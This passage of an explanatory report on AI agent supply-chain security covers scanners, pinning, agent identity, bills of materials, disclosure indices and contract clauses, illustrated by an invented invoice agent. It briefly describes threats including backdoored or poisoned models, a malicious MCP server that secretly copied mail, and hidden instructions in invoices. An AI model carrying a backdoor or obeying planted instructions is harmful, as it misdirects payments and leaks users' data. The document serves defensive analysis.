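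Kraishan's figure has been corrected. The scanner reported serious weaknesses in 11.1% of servers, but a manual check of 294 findings of all kinds confirmed only 56%. Most of the confirmed weaknesses were ordinary configuration mistakes, such as a server that accepts connections without a login.

Scanners often disagree about the same skill. In the data from Koc and colleagues, at least one of three scanners flagged 52.8% of skills, and all three flagged 0.69%. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33.

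The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for skills that could do a lot of damage, whether or not anyone intends it. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%.

Scanners also miss suspicious skills and raise false alarms. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best of three scanners flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers also thought that about a quarter of the skills no scanner had flagged needed a closer look. Holzbauer and colleagues found many false alarms. They took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and compared each skill with the rest of its software project,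 and only 15 still looked suspicious. Some of the other 2,872 may still be malicious, though, because a careful attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

A supplier's statement that its tools "passed a security scan" therefore means little unless it names the scanner and what the scanner looks for. Popularity doesn't help much either. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of weaknesses.

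### Checks on publishers, tools and agents

The official MCP registry requires publishers to prove they control the GitHub account or web domain that appears in a server's name. This would have made it hard for phanpak to register a server under Postmark's domain. It wouldn't have helped people who installed the package directly from npm, and it doesn't show that a publisher is honest.

Someone else can also take over the account that hosts a skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found that two marketplaces linked to 121 skills on GitHub whose original owners had renamed or abandoned their accounts. Anyone could have registered the old account names and replaced the skills, and the marketplaces would have kept sending users to the same addresses.

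Pinning protects against later changes to a tool's definition, which includes its name, description and input format. When the deployer approves a tool, the deployer's software saves a hash of the definition and blocks the tool if the hash ever differs. If the publisher also signs the definition, the deployer can tell who wrote it. A matching hash proves that the model receives the same description the deployer approved, but not that the tool still does the same thing. The BCC line in postmark-mcp was in the code, so the description could have stayed the same.

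Pinning the whole package would have blocked version 1.0.16 until someone reviewed it. Whole-package pinning works only for software the deployer or supplier runs. The accounting MCP server runs on its maker's machines, so the wholesaler can pin its descriptions but not its code. Pinning a skill like money-radar would also have missed changes to the list it downloaded. Signing is less common than pinning. Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, list it as a proposed step that ClawHub had not yet introduced.

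Agents from different firms can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, address, abilities and login requirements, which the publisher can choose to sign. If a timber merchant's billing agent contacts the invoice agent, a valid signature ties the card to the merchant's key. The signature covers only what the merchant chose to write, and doesn't show which model the billing agent uses, whether the agent can do what the card says, or whether the wholesaler owes the money.

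Many agents act through an employee's account, which makes their actions hard to tell apart from the employee's. The wholesaler can give the invoice agent its own account. The log then shows which actions used the agent's credentials, and the administrator can revoke the agent's access without locking out a clerk. The log still can't show whether the agent or someone who stole its token took an action, or why the agent took it.

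Standards for agent identities are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The comment period closed in April. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and still invites feedback. In 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published principles for agent systems that recommend giving each agent only the permissions its purpose requires. A deployer can do this without waiting for a standard.

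### Limits that hold whatever the model is

Suppose the wholesaler lets the agent prepare payments. The wholesaler's bank accepts them only to accounts already on file, up to $5,000 a day, and a clerk has to approve any new account. If the model has a backdoor, it might pay a genuine supplier twice or too early, but it could not send money to a stranger's account. If the wholesaler noticed after three days, the agent would have misdirected at most $15,000, all of it to firms the wholesaler already deals with. The wholesaler can work out these limits without knowing the base model, the training data or the results of any backdoor scan.

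The bank has to enforce the limit, because a setting in the supplier's scaffold, such as "ask before paying", depends on software that the supplier can change at any time. If the bank enforces it, the wholesaler relies on a firm that has no part in building the agent. The wholesaler also needs less evidence about the model, because the model can do less harm.

The main objection is that an agent needs real access to be useful, and it can do harm with that access. Agents are also getting more access. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's study of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that change something in an outside system rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The postmark-mcp package needed permission to send mail, and it used that permission to steal mail. In the data from Koc and colleagues, ClawHub rated a skill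 that copies a user's meeting notes clean, while SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100. Both results are defensible because the skill needs access to private notes to do its job.

Limits on what an agent can do can't replace all other evidence about it. An invoice agent could stay within every limit and still book a false bill from a firm already on file. Requiring a clerk to approve every action would catch some false bills, but it would also remove most of the reason for buying the agent. People who approve hundreds of routine requests also tend to stop reading them.

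It is better to save the clerk's attention for the few actions that could do the most damage. If ten of the month's 400 invoices give new bank details, the clerk can phone those ten firms, using numbers already on file. The calls protect against a backdoored model, a stolen token and an ordinary forged invoice.

Confidentiality is harder to protect this way. The agent has to read all 400 invoices, so the supplier's servers receive the prices and account numbers in them. The wholesaler can send less data, for example by removing pages the agent doesn't need, but it has no technical control over what the supplier does with the rest.

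## What does an AI bill of materials record?

The wholesaler can't see what happens on the supplier's servers, but it can ask the supplier to state in writing what the agent contains and where the invoices go. An AI bill of materials is such a statement in a standard format that software can read. Governments usually call it an "SBOM for AI".

### From software lists to AI lists

In May 2021, five months after FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds attack, a US executive order gave the Commerce Department 60 days to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which lists seven data fields: a component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers, and the software that includes it, plus the record's author and timestamp.

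These fields let software match each component with entries in outside databases, especially those of known security flaws. Suppose the invoice agent's SBOM lists version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, the release that carried malware in October 2026. The wholesaler's software could match that entry with a public warning as soon as one appeared. Without the SBOM, the wholesaler would have to think to ask the supplier whether the agent used LiteLLM.

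CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, replaced the 2021 list in July. It has 17 fields, including a hash and a licence for each component and the author's signature on the record. An author who leaves information out should now state whether it is unknown or being withheld. This helps a deployer distinguish a supplier that never learned what data its base model was trained on from one that refuses to name the base model.

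The 17 fields apply to AI software too, but CISA added none specifically for models or datasets. An ordinary SBOM for the invoice agent could list the scaffold's libraries, and perhaps the model as a file, but it has no field for the invoices used in fine-tuning.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have tried to fill that gap. In June 2025, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group set out the idea and a rough outline of the contents in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. Experts then spent seven months turning the outline into definitions, which the group published in May 2026 as *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. These elements are voluntary and are meant to be added to those of an ordinary SBOM.

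### The seven clusters

The 2026 document sorts its elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 10 | Author, signature, date, tool that generated it |
| The whole system | 9 | Producer, components, data flow, use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Producer, description, hash, training, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, provenance, hash, sensitivity |
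| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime |

That makes 50 elements. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gives a total of 48 without showing the count.

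The **model producer** element can list several companies, including those that did the original training and the fine-tuning. A full record for Cursor's Composer 2 would have listed both Cursor and Moonshot AI.

**Lineage.** The base model has no element of its own. It belongs in the model's description, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. A supplier could write a long description that leaves out the base model, and software would have trouble detecting the omission. A deployer that wants to know the base model should ask for it explicitly.

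**Model hash.** This is a hash of the weights or another model file. An author without access to the file should write "unknown", as a supplier that builds its agent on GPT or Claude will always have to.

Under **training properties**, the supplier describes the kinds of training the model received, for example by linking to a model card (a short published description of a model). If the entry is only a link, someone can edit the linked page without changing the record.

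**Dataset provenance and hash.** Provenance covers who supplied the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. For artificial data, it also covers the method used to generate it, so the wholesaler could learn whether a model had written some of the training invoices. The hash identifies the exact file.

The **system data flow** element describes how data moves between the agent's parts and to outside services. A related element, data usage, can cover what the supplier logs and whether it uses customers' data to improve the model. These may be the most valuable entries for the wholesaler, because it can't get any of this information from its own logs.

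The list is weaker on what an agent is allowed to do. It mentions tools only as an example of supporting software, and access controls only as an example of a security measure. A supplier could fill in all 50 elements without mentioning that the agent can delete email. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system can make decisions by itself. The group agreed that this element could help in judging how much damage a compromised system might do, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules.

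### A shorter list

Friedman and Leiserson argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some of its elements, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties," too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs, which drew on software companies and independent researchers as well as officials. In their memo, he and Leiserson criticize the G7 for not consulting as widely.

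The memo proposes 18 fields as a starting point, to accompany a full SBOM. It sets aside several others as not yet ready to become general requirements.

| | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, other identifiers | Name, version or date, location |
| Integrity | Hash or equivalent | Hash or equivalent |
| Governance | Licence | Licence, sensitivity |
| Provenance | Direct supplier, original maker, parent model, documentation | Direct supplier, creator, documentation |
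| Not ready to require | Role in the system | Original sources, parent datasets, country of origin, processing history |

The list has a separate field for the parent model and distinguishes a model's direct supplier from its original maker. If the invoice agent's supplier had downloaded a quantized copy from an unaffiliated user on Hugging Face, the record would include both that user and the laboratory that made the original model.

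The fields in the last row are hard to fill in for practical reasons. A dataset collected from the web comes from many countries. A company that receives data somebody else has cleaned may not know what they removed. Friedman and Leiserson also want more work on a model's intended uses, because companies have no shared vocabulary for describing them.

These are good reasons not to require the fields yet, but the shorter list gives a deployer little help with poisoned data. A dataset's name, creator and hash don't show that part of it came from web pages anyone could edit. The memo acknowledges that the largest AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret. It proposes recording each gap as a "known unknown", in the hope that customers will start to object to the gaps.

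### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 elements describe what to record, but a supplier also needs a file format to record it in. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and advises organisations to accept either.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. A CycloneDX file lists components, and each component has a type. The types in CycloneDX version 1.7 include "machine-learning-model" and "data" as well as ordinary ones such as "library". CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives an example of a speech model built on an earlier model. An entry for the invoice agent's model could follow the same layout (with the hash shortened here):

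```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "invoice-model",
  "version": "2.3",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-base-model",
      "version": "1.0"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "invoice-booking",
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "old-invoices" }]
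    }
  }
}
```

The "ancestors" part names the base model. The "datasets" line points to a separate entry of type "data", which can have its own hash. CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component, so a supplier could leave out everything else and still have a valid entry.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, began as a way to record software licences. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the 36 fields for AI that version 3.0 added. SPDX puts the model and the dataset in separate entries and connects them with a named relationship, such as "trainedOn". It also has the autonomy field that the G7 list lacks, which accepts only yes, no or no statement.

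For the wholesaler, the choice of format matters much less than how many of the optional fields the supplier fills in.

### Signed statements about each component

In either format, one author can describe the whole agent, including parts that other firms made. TAIBOM, the scheme by Safronov and colleagues, instead divides the record into separate signed statements. Each dataset, piece of training code, settings file and set of weights has its own statement, which gives a version and a hash and links to the statements for whatever went into that item.

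For the invoice agent, the laboratory could sign a statement about the base model's weights. The supplier could sign statements about the old invoices, its training code and the fine-tuned weights. The wholesaler could then follow the links from the fine-tuned weights back to the laboratory and see which firm vouches for each step.

The links also help after somebody discovers a flaw. If a library used in training turns out to be malicious, the links identify every model trained with it, even if the supplier has since removed the library. An SBOM of the software now in use wouldn't show which models were affected.

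The entry above connects a dataset to a model, and SPDX 3.0 has fields made for datasets. Safronov and colleagues say that CycloneDX can't tie a dataset to a particular model and that SPDX treats datasets as ordinary files, but those criticisms don't fit the current formats well. Their better argument is that the connection between a dataset and a model is only a name in a file, with no cryptographic evidence behind it.

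### Recording what an agent may do

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a record of an agent's powers. It refers to the SBOM and AIBOM for the components and adds fields for:

- each tool's source, permissions and side effects
- how much the agent may do by itself, which actions need a person's approval, and whether there is an emergency stop
- what the agent remembers, for how long, and how sensitive it is
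- how much its credentials allow
- which other agents it can pass work to
- which prompts, tool calls and approvals it logs

A supplier can give a hash of the agent's instructions instead of the text. The wholesaler could then tell whether the instructions had changed without learning the supplier's secrets.

To test the format, Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their comparison software found all 33 and classified each one correctly. This was an easy test, because they made the changes in the same fields that the software compares. If a supplier gave its agent a new tool and didn't update the record, the software would not detect the change.

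They also report that their format covers 14 of 16 important features, while existing AIBOMs cover the equivalent of 1.5. But they chose the features themselves, and most concern the agent powers their format was designed to record.

The records showed that many agents would leave little evidence after an incident. On a 100-point scale for logging and related safeguards, the coding agents averaged 34.6 and the agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.0. The researchers devised the scale themselves, so the exact numbers mean little, but both averages are low.

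Friedman and Leiserson doubt that any fixed list can fully describe an agent. Some systems start an agent for one task, connect it to whatever tools the task needs and shut it down afterwards. A bill of materials can list the components the supplier used to build the system, but not everything the system is doing at a given moment. This matters less for the invoice agent, which uses the same two servers every day.

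### How suppliers produce the records

Filling in dozens of fields by hand for every release would take a lot of time, and the facts are usually spread over several systems. AIGen, a tool that Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe, collects them automatically:

1. The supplier writes a settings file that lists the fields to fill in and the sources to try for each, in order of preference.
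2. The tool gathers facts from MLflow (a program that logs training runs), GitHub, Hugging Face and Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. If one source has no answer, it tries the next.
3. For descriptive fields, such as the model's limitations, a language model reads the training code and documentation and writes the text. It can run on the supplier's own machines, so that private code stays there.
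4. The tool writes an SPDX 3.0 file and checks it. If a required field is missing, the tool notes the gap for a person to fix and carries on.

Pepe and colleagues tried AIGen on eight open-source projects, including one that analyses chest X-rays and one that predicts air quality. It produced 124 fields, and the team rated 59% perfect and 32% good. The rest had serious gaps or factual errors.

The fields copied from MLflow and Kaggle were consistently perfect. The language model's summaries of the code were often good, but they sometimes included false details or lost context in long files. Its descriptions of limitations were also weak, because a project's files often don't mention them. A deployer that receives such a record should ask which fields a language model wrote, since the description of limitations may be the least reliable part even if it reads well.

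The test was also easier than most real cases because the researchers had added MLflow logging to all eight projects beforehand. The tool would have far less to collect from a supplier that never logged its training runs.

Another approach is to record what a program loads while it runs, instead of relying on its documentation. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes software that hashes the model file, records each library as the program loads it, and looks up known flaws in those libraries. The paper reports a test on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, run in a simulated secure research facility. An agent's supplier could do the same on its own servers, but the supplier would still control the machine that produced the record.

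### A record for the invoice agent

A one-page record for the invoice agent might combine the most useful G7 elements with fields from AgentRiskBOM. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | On the G7 list? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and signature | The supplier, 1 December 2026 | Yes | Deployer: verify the signature |
| Base model | Open-base-model 1.0 | Within the description | With supplier's help: compare the weights |
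| Hash of fine-tuned weights | 9f2c... | Yes | With supplier's help: remote attestation |
| Base model's training data | Unknown to the supplier | Yes | On trust |
| Fine-tuning file | 10,000 old invoices, hash 41d7... | Yes | With supplier's help: an auditor hashes the file |
| Source of those invoices | Earlier customers; none artificial | Yes | On trust |
| Scaffold | Version 5.1, SBOM attached | Yes | With supplier's help: inspect the code |
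| Mail server | Release 1.4.2, hash c08a... | Yes | With supplier's help: inspect the running copy |
| Accounting tools | Look up order, enter bill, refer to clerk | As an example | Deployer: read the server's tool list |
| Mail permissions | Read one mailbox | No | Deployer: read the OAuth grant |
| Approval points | A clerk approves new bank details | No | Deployer: send a test invoice |
| Where invoices go | Supplier's servers at one hosting firm | Yes | On trust |
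| Training on customers' invoices | None | Yes | With supplier's help: test with withheld invoices |
| Storage of invoices | Deleted after 30 days | Yes | On trust |

The wholesaler can check four of the 14 entries by itself. One is the signature, and the other three concern systems where the wholesaler has its own account. It can't independently check any entry about the model or its training data, although those two subjects make up almost half of the G7 list.

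The wholesaler can easily check the two entries that aren't on the G7 list, mail permissions and approval points. It should ask for both even if the supplier offers a complete G7 record, so it can compare the supplier's declaration with what the agent can do.

Some checks that need the supplier's help would confirm only part of an entry. For example, a matching hash for the fine-tuning file doesn't show that the supplier trained on it. Accepting an entry marked "unknown" also takes some trust in the supplier, which may know more than it admits.

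The record describes the agent on one date. CISA advises suppliers to issue a new SBOM with every version, but acknowledges that hosted software can change so often that the records might overwhelm both supplier and customer. If the invoice agent's supplier retrained its model each month, the hash of the weights would change each time, and the fine-tuning file probably would too. The wholesaler's software could accept those changes automatically and alert the administrator only when the base model, the tools or the permissions changed.

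## Does an AI bill of materials help a deployer?

An AIBOM is most useful when someone announces that a component is dangerous. Friedman and Leiserson, who want governments to require AIBOMs eventually, concede that the records alone do little for a customer's security. The records help the customer respond faster to new information.

Suppose a company runs 50 agents from 40 suppliers, and a researcher reports malware in a popular library. If the company has up-to-date records of each agent's components in a standard format, its software can search all 50 in minutes. Otherwise, somebody has to email 40 suppliers and wait, and some suppliers will first have to find out what their own product contains. The wholesaler has only one agent, so an email would work nearly as well if the supplier answers.

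A standard record can also help before anything goes wrong. The wholesaler might not notice that a brochure for the invoice agent never mentions the base model, but a blank parent model field on a form is obvious. Buyers can also compare which fields competing suppliers leave blank, and Friedman and Leiserson hope this will push suppliers to avoid poorly sourced components.

That comparison works only if suppliers fill in the same fields in the same way, which is the practical reason the two authors complain that the G7 list sets no real minimum. They warn that without an agreed minimum, each customer will ask for something different, and some suppliers will spend money collecting data that hardly helps anyone manage risk.

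### How accurate ordinary SBOMs are

Companies have used SBOMs for longer than AIBOMs, so most of the evidence comes from there. Researchers can check an SBOM against the program's lock file, in which a package manager records the exact version of every library it selected. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, using three popular SBOM generators:

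| Generator | JavaScript libraries found | Rust libraries found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy deliberately leave out many development dependencies, the libraries used to build or test a program but not to run it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production libraries and none of the 4,930 development ones, but it lists both kinds for projects that use certain other package managers. Prado and colleagues largely blame the SBOM standards, which specify how to describe a library but not which libraries to include.

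When the researchers removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A customer that searched an empty SBOM for a malicious library would find no match and might conclude that the product was safe.

The generators also recorded the same library version in different ways. One project used a library from GitHub instead of the usual registry. Trivy listed the library's version as 0.1.3, cdxgen as a 40-character commit hash, and Syft as a web address. A search for version 0.1.3 would have found it only in Trivy's record. None of the three tools ever filled in a component's supplier, although that field has been on the US minimum list since 2021.

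Results for Python are also mediocre. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that SBOM tools were moderately accurate at detecting packages and generally poor at describing them. gh-sbom gave the right version 66.6% of the time, and most other tools did considerably worse.

Suppliers can avoid many of these errors by always generating SBOMs from lock files. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested this on 2,414 projects in four programming languages and got accurate, consistent records. It then ran vulnerability scanners on the SBOMs. Of the alerts checked by hand, 92.0% were false alarms, mostly because the known flaw was in library code that the program never ran.

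Tracing which functions the program calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. If it removed no real alerts, 100 alerts would shrink to about 43, of which eight would be real. The invoice agent's supplier could do this tracing, but the wholesaler couldn't, because it doesn't have the scaffold's code. The supplier could send its conclusions in a standard format called VEX, which can mark a flaw as not affecting the product. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX communicates such claims without checking them.

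Scan results also depend on the choice of scanner. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools scanned the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies.

False alarms are less of a problem with releases that are malicious from the start. The TanStack malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package, so any match deserved an alert, regardless of which functions the program called.

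These studies tested tools, so they don't show how many customers use the SBOMs they receive. Even an accurate SBOM doesn't protect anyone unless someone searches it. The industry may have concentrated on producing SBOMs. In a survey of SBOM tools cited by Prado and colleagues, generating them was the most common function, available in 64% of the tools.

### Objections to AIBOMs

An entry for a software library is useful because a deployer can look up that version's known flaws in public databases. Little comparable exists for models and datasets. If the invoice agent's record lists "Open-base-model 1.0", the wholesaler has no standard place to check whether anyone has found a backdoor in that model or poisoned examples in its training data.

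Radanliev and colleagues report that their software, when tested, matched vulnerabilities with 96.2% precision and reduced manual oversight by 63%. It found these matches by looking up the libraries around the model in two public vulnerability databases. For the model itself, it recorded details such as a hash and the settings, but had no similar database to check them against.

Supporters can reply that names have to come first, because nobody can match a warning to a model without an agreed identifier. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes one in its list for this kind of lookup. Published research can also fill part of the gap. A firm that knows its coding agent runs on DeepSeek-R1 can find CrowdStrike's tests of that model. But somebody has to search for such research and judge whether it applies, which would be slow for a company with 50 agents.

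Another weakness is that the supplier writes the record, so it can leave out an embarrassing component or repeat a mistake from upstream. Friedman and Leiserson propose that suppliers start by keeping component records internally and only attesting to having them. They see a similar danger in this approach, because suppliers may not bother to collect enough data if the requirements are vague.

A written entry is still better than none because someone can prove it wrong. If the supplier names one base model and an auditor's lineage test strongly suggests another, the wholesaler can challenge a specific statement. What the wholesaler can do next depends on its contract.

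Hosted agents can also change faster than their documents. Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, the malicious release from the second attack, was available for less than two hours. Suppose a supplier's build system installed it at noon and replaced it that evening. A record updated once a month would never have listed it. To capture it, the supplier would need to generate a record with every build and keep the old ones, because after an attack the deployer needs to know what was running at the time.

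Automation doesn't fully solve this. If the supplier buys access to a laboratory's model under a general name and the laboratory replaces the model, the supplier's build doesn't change, so its software would generate the same entry as before.

The last objection is that a list of parts doesn't describe behaviour, and Friedman and Leiserson accept it. Two invoice agents with identical AIBOMs could act differently if one had just read an invoice containing a hidden instruction. An AIBOM can at most lead the deployer to other evidence. The memo's proposed fields include links to evaluation reports, which are useful only if the supplier or the laboratory has published tests.

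Friedman and Leiserson propose that suppliers record gaps as "known unknowns", which takes almost no effort and stops them from leaving the gaps unmentioned. But if nearly every supplier writes "unknown" in the same fields, the entries won't help a buyer choose between suppliers. Whether this happens depends on how much suppliers and laboratories are willing to disclose.

### What suppliers and laboratories disclose now

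Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents in their 2025 index. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. In these fields, 66% of entries were empty for enterprise agents, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

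Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Products from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one field. Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability tests, but only five had any results from the developer's own safety tests.

Some suppliers may tell paying customers more than they publish, and the index wouldn't show this. But Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

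The laboratories that make base models withhold different information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from stricter questions, as only nine indicators stayed the same, and from a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

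Three groups of indicators cover much of what an AIBOM should contain. The table gives the share of available points that selected companies earned in each:

| Company and model | How it acquired the data | Size and contents of the data | Facts about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
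| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 38% |

Nearly all the agents Staufer and colleagues studied relied on models from the first three companies. An accurate AIBOM for a typical agent would therefore mark most fields about the base model's training data as "unknown". A supplier that starts from Qwen or Llama can say much more about the model itself but little more about the data. IBM's score suggests that the secrecy is mostly a choice, because a commercial laboratory can disclose all of this and stay in business.

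Disclosure of lineage was somewhat better, with seven of the 13 companies revealing which other models their own model derived from or how it depended on them. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, and the leading laboratories have since released new ones, so individual scores may have changed.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic AIBOM generator on the public pages of the Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The 97,940 resulting records had an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7.

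Even a score of 54 overstates how useful the records are to a deployer. The average record earned all 20 points for required fields, such as the name and version of the file format, which the generator fills in automatically. It earned only about six of the 30 points for the model card, which covers most of what a deployer would want to know.

| Information | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
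| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Almost every record had text in the description field, but in all except 211 it was a placeholder. Software that checks only whether the field is empty would have accepted nearly all of them.

Some gaps may come from the generator rather than the publishers. None of the 97,940 records had an entry for intended use, although model cards were created partly to report it. The generator probably failed to find this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's method of extracting facts may have affected the results.

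A high score isn't strong evidence of good provenance either. Many of the 269 top-scoring records described quantized or republished copies of well-known models. Such a copy can score well because its page has the right links and tags, even if outsiders can't recreate the file from the original weights.

Empty fields seem to carry some information. Among models with both a named dataset and a linked research paper, 49% also listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. A buyer who finds several important fields empty can reasonably expect the rest of the documentation to be poor too.

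### Six incidents, with an accurate AIBOM

Past incidents are a more direct test of how much an AIBOM helps a deployer. Suppose that in each case the supplier had provided a complete, accurate AIBOM with a full SBOM and updated it with every build, and that the customer's software had checked it daily. These assumptions are generous, given how incomplete real records are.

| Incident | Effect of an accurate AIBOM | Reason |
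|---|---|---|
| Drift | No difference | The attacker stole genuine tokens from the supplier. Customers could already see Drift's access in their own Salesforce and Google settings. |
| Context.ai and Vercel | No difference | Vercel had bought nothing from Context.ai, so nobody there would have received a record before an employee connected the product. |
| LiteLLM, both attacks | Faster response | Customers could have found agents with the malicious versions once a warning appeared. The record would have given no reason to reject those versions earlier. |
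| TanStack | Faster response | Software could have checked each agent against a list of 84 malicious versions and added more as the worm spread. |
| Composer 2 | Prevented the surprise | The record would have named Kimi K2.5 on the day of the launch. |
| postmark-mcp | Faster response, perhaps some prevention | Companies could have found copies that were still forwarding mail. A truthful publisher field might also have warned some of them off. |

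An AIBOM wouldn't have stopped any of the attacks, though it might have prevented some postmark-mcp installations. In the three cases where it would have sped up the response, the useful part is the ordinary software list. A good SBOM that included the MCP servers would have done as well, and Friedman and Leiserson say an SBOM should cover the software that connects an agent to its tools.

Real SBOMs might have helped less than the table suggests. The TanStack malware ran on installation, so it could infect a programmer's computer or a build server through a library that never became part of the finished product. Syft and Trivy often leave out these development dependencies. A supplier that used either tool could have sent its customers a clean SBOM while the malware was stealing passwords from the supplier's build system.

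In the postmark-mcp case, the main visible sign of the impersonation was the publisher's name, "phanpak". None of the generators that Prado and colleagues tested would have recorded it, because the supplier is another field they leave empty. Even if the name had been recorded, somebody would have had to notice that it wasn't Postmark's.

Composer 2 is the only case in which the AI part of the record would have mattered, and only if the record had been accurate. Cursor knew which model it had started from but left the name out of its announcement, and it could have left the name out of an AIBOM too. A required field for the parent model would at least have forced Cursor to choose between naming Kimi, leaving the field visibly blank and making a false statement.

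The six incidents may understate the value of the AI fields, because none of them began with a poisoned model or dataset. If a laboratory announced that one release of its open-weight model contained a backdoor, every agent fine-tuned from that release could be affected. A deployer with an accurate lineage field could find its affected agents the same day. The wholesaler has no such field, so it would have to ask its supplier.

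## What can contracts, certificates and laws make a supplier disclose?

A supplier has to disclose information about its agent only if a contract or a law requires it. These obligations differ in what the supplier must disclose, who receives the information and who checks it. A contract can require the supplier to disclose everything to the deployer, while the relevant laws mostly require disclosure to regulators or to other firms in the supply chain.

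### Contract clauses

Standard terms for hosted software often commit the supplier to very little. The table uses invented examples to compare vague wording with wording that would help the wholesaler.

| Subject | Vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | "We use leading AI models." | "The agent runs on Open-base-model 1.0, which we fine-tuned." |
| Changes | "We may improve the service at any time." | "We will give 14 days' notice before we change the base model, the tools or the hosting firm." |
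| Subcontractors | "We work with trusted partners." | A list of every firm that receives invoice text, with its country |
| Audit | "We hold industry certifications." | "After an incident, an independent auditor may inspect our logs, training records and weights." |
| Liability | At most one year's fees, whatever the cause | A higher limit for stolen tokens and for false statements about components |

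The notice clause can be hard for a supplier to keep. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing* (2026), a law firm's advice to buyers, points out that the main contractor often depends on outside models it doesn't fully control. A supplier that calls a laboratory's model under a general name may learn of a change only afterwards. The supplier does control which version it calls, so it could promise to use only a dated one. The wholesaler can roughly check that promise by rerunning its 200 old invoices.

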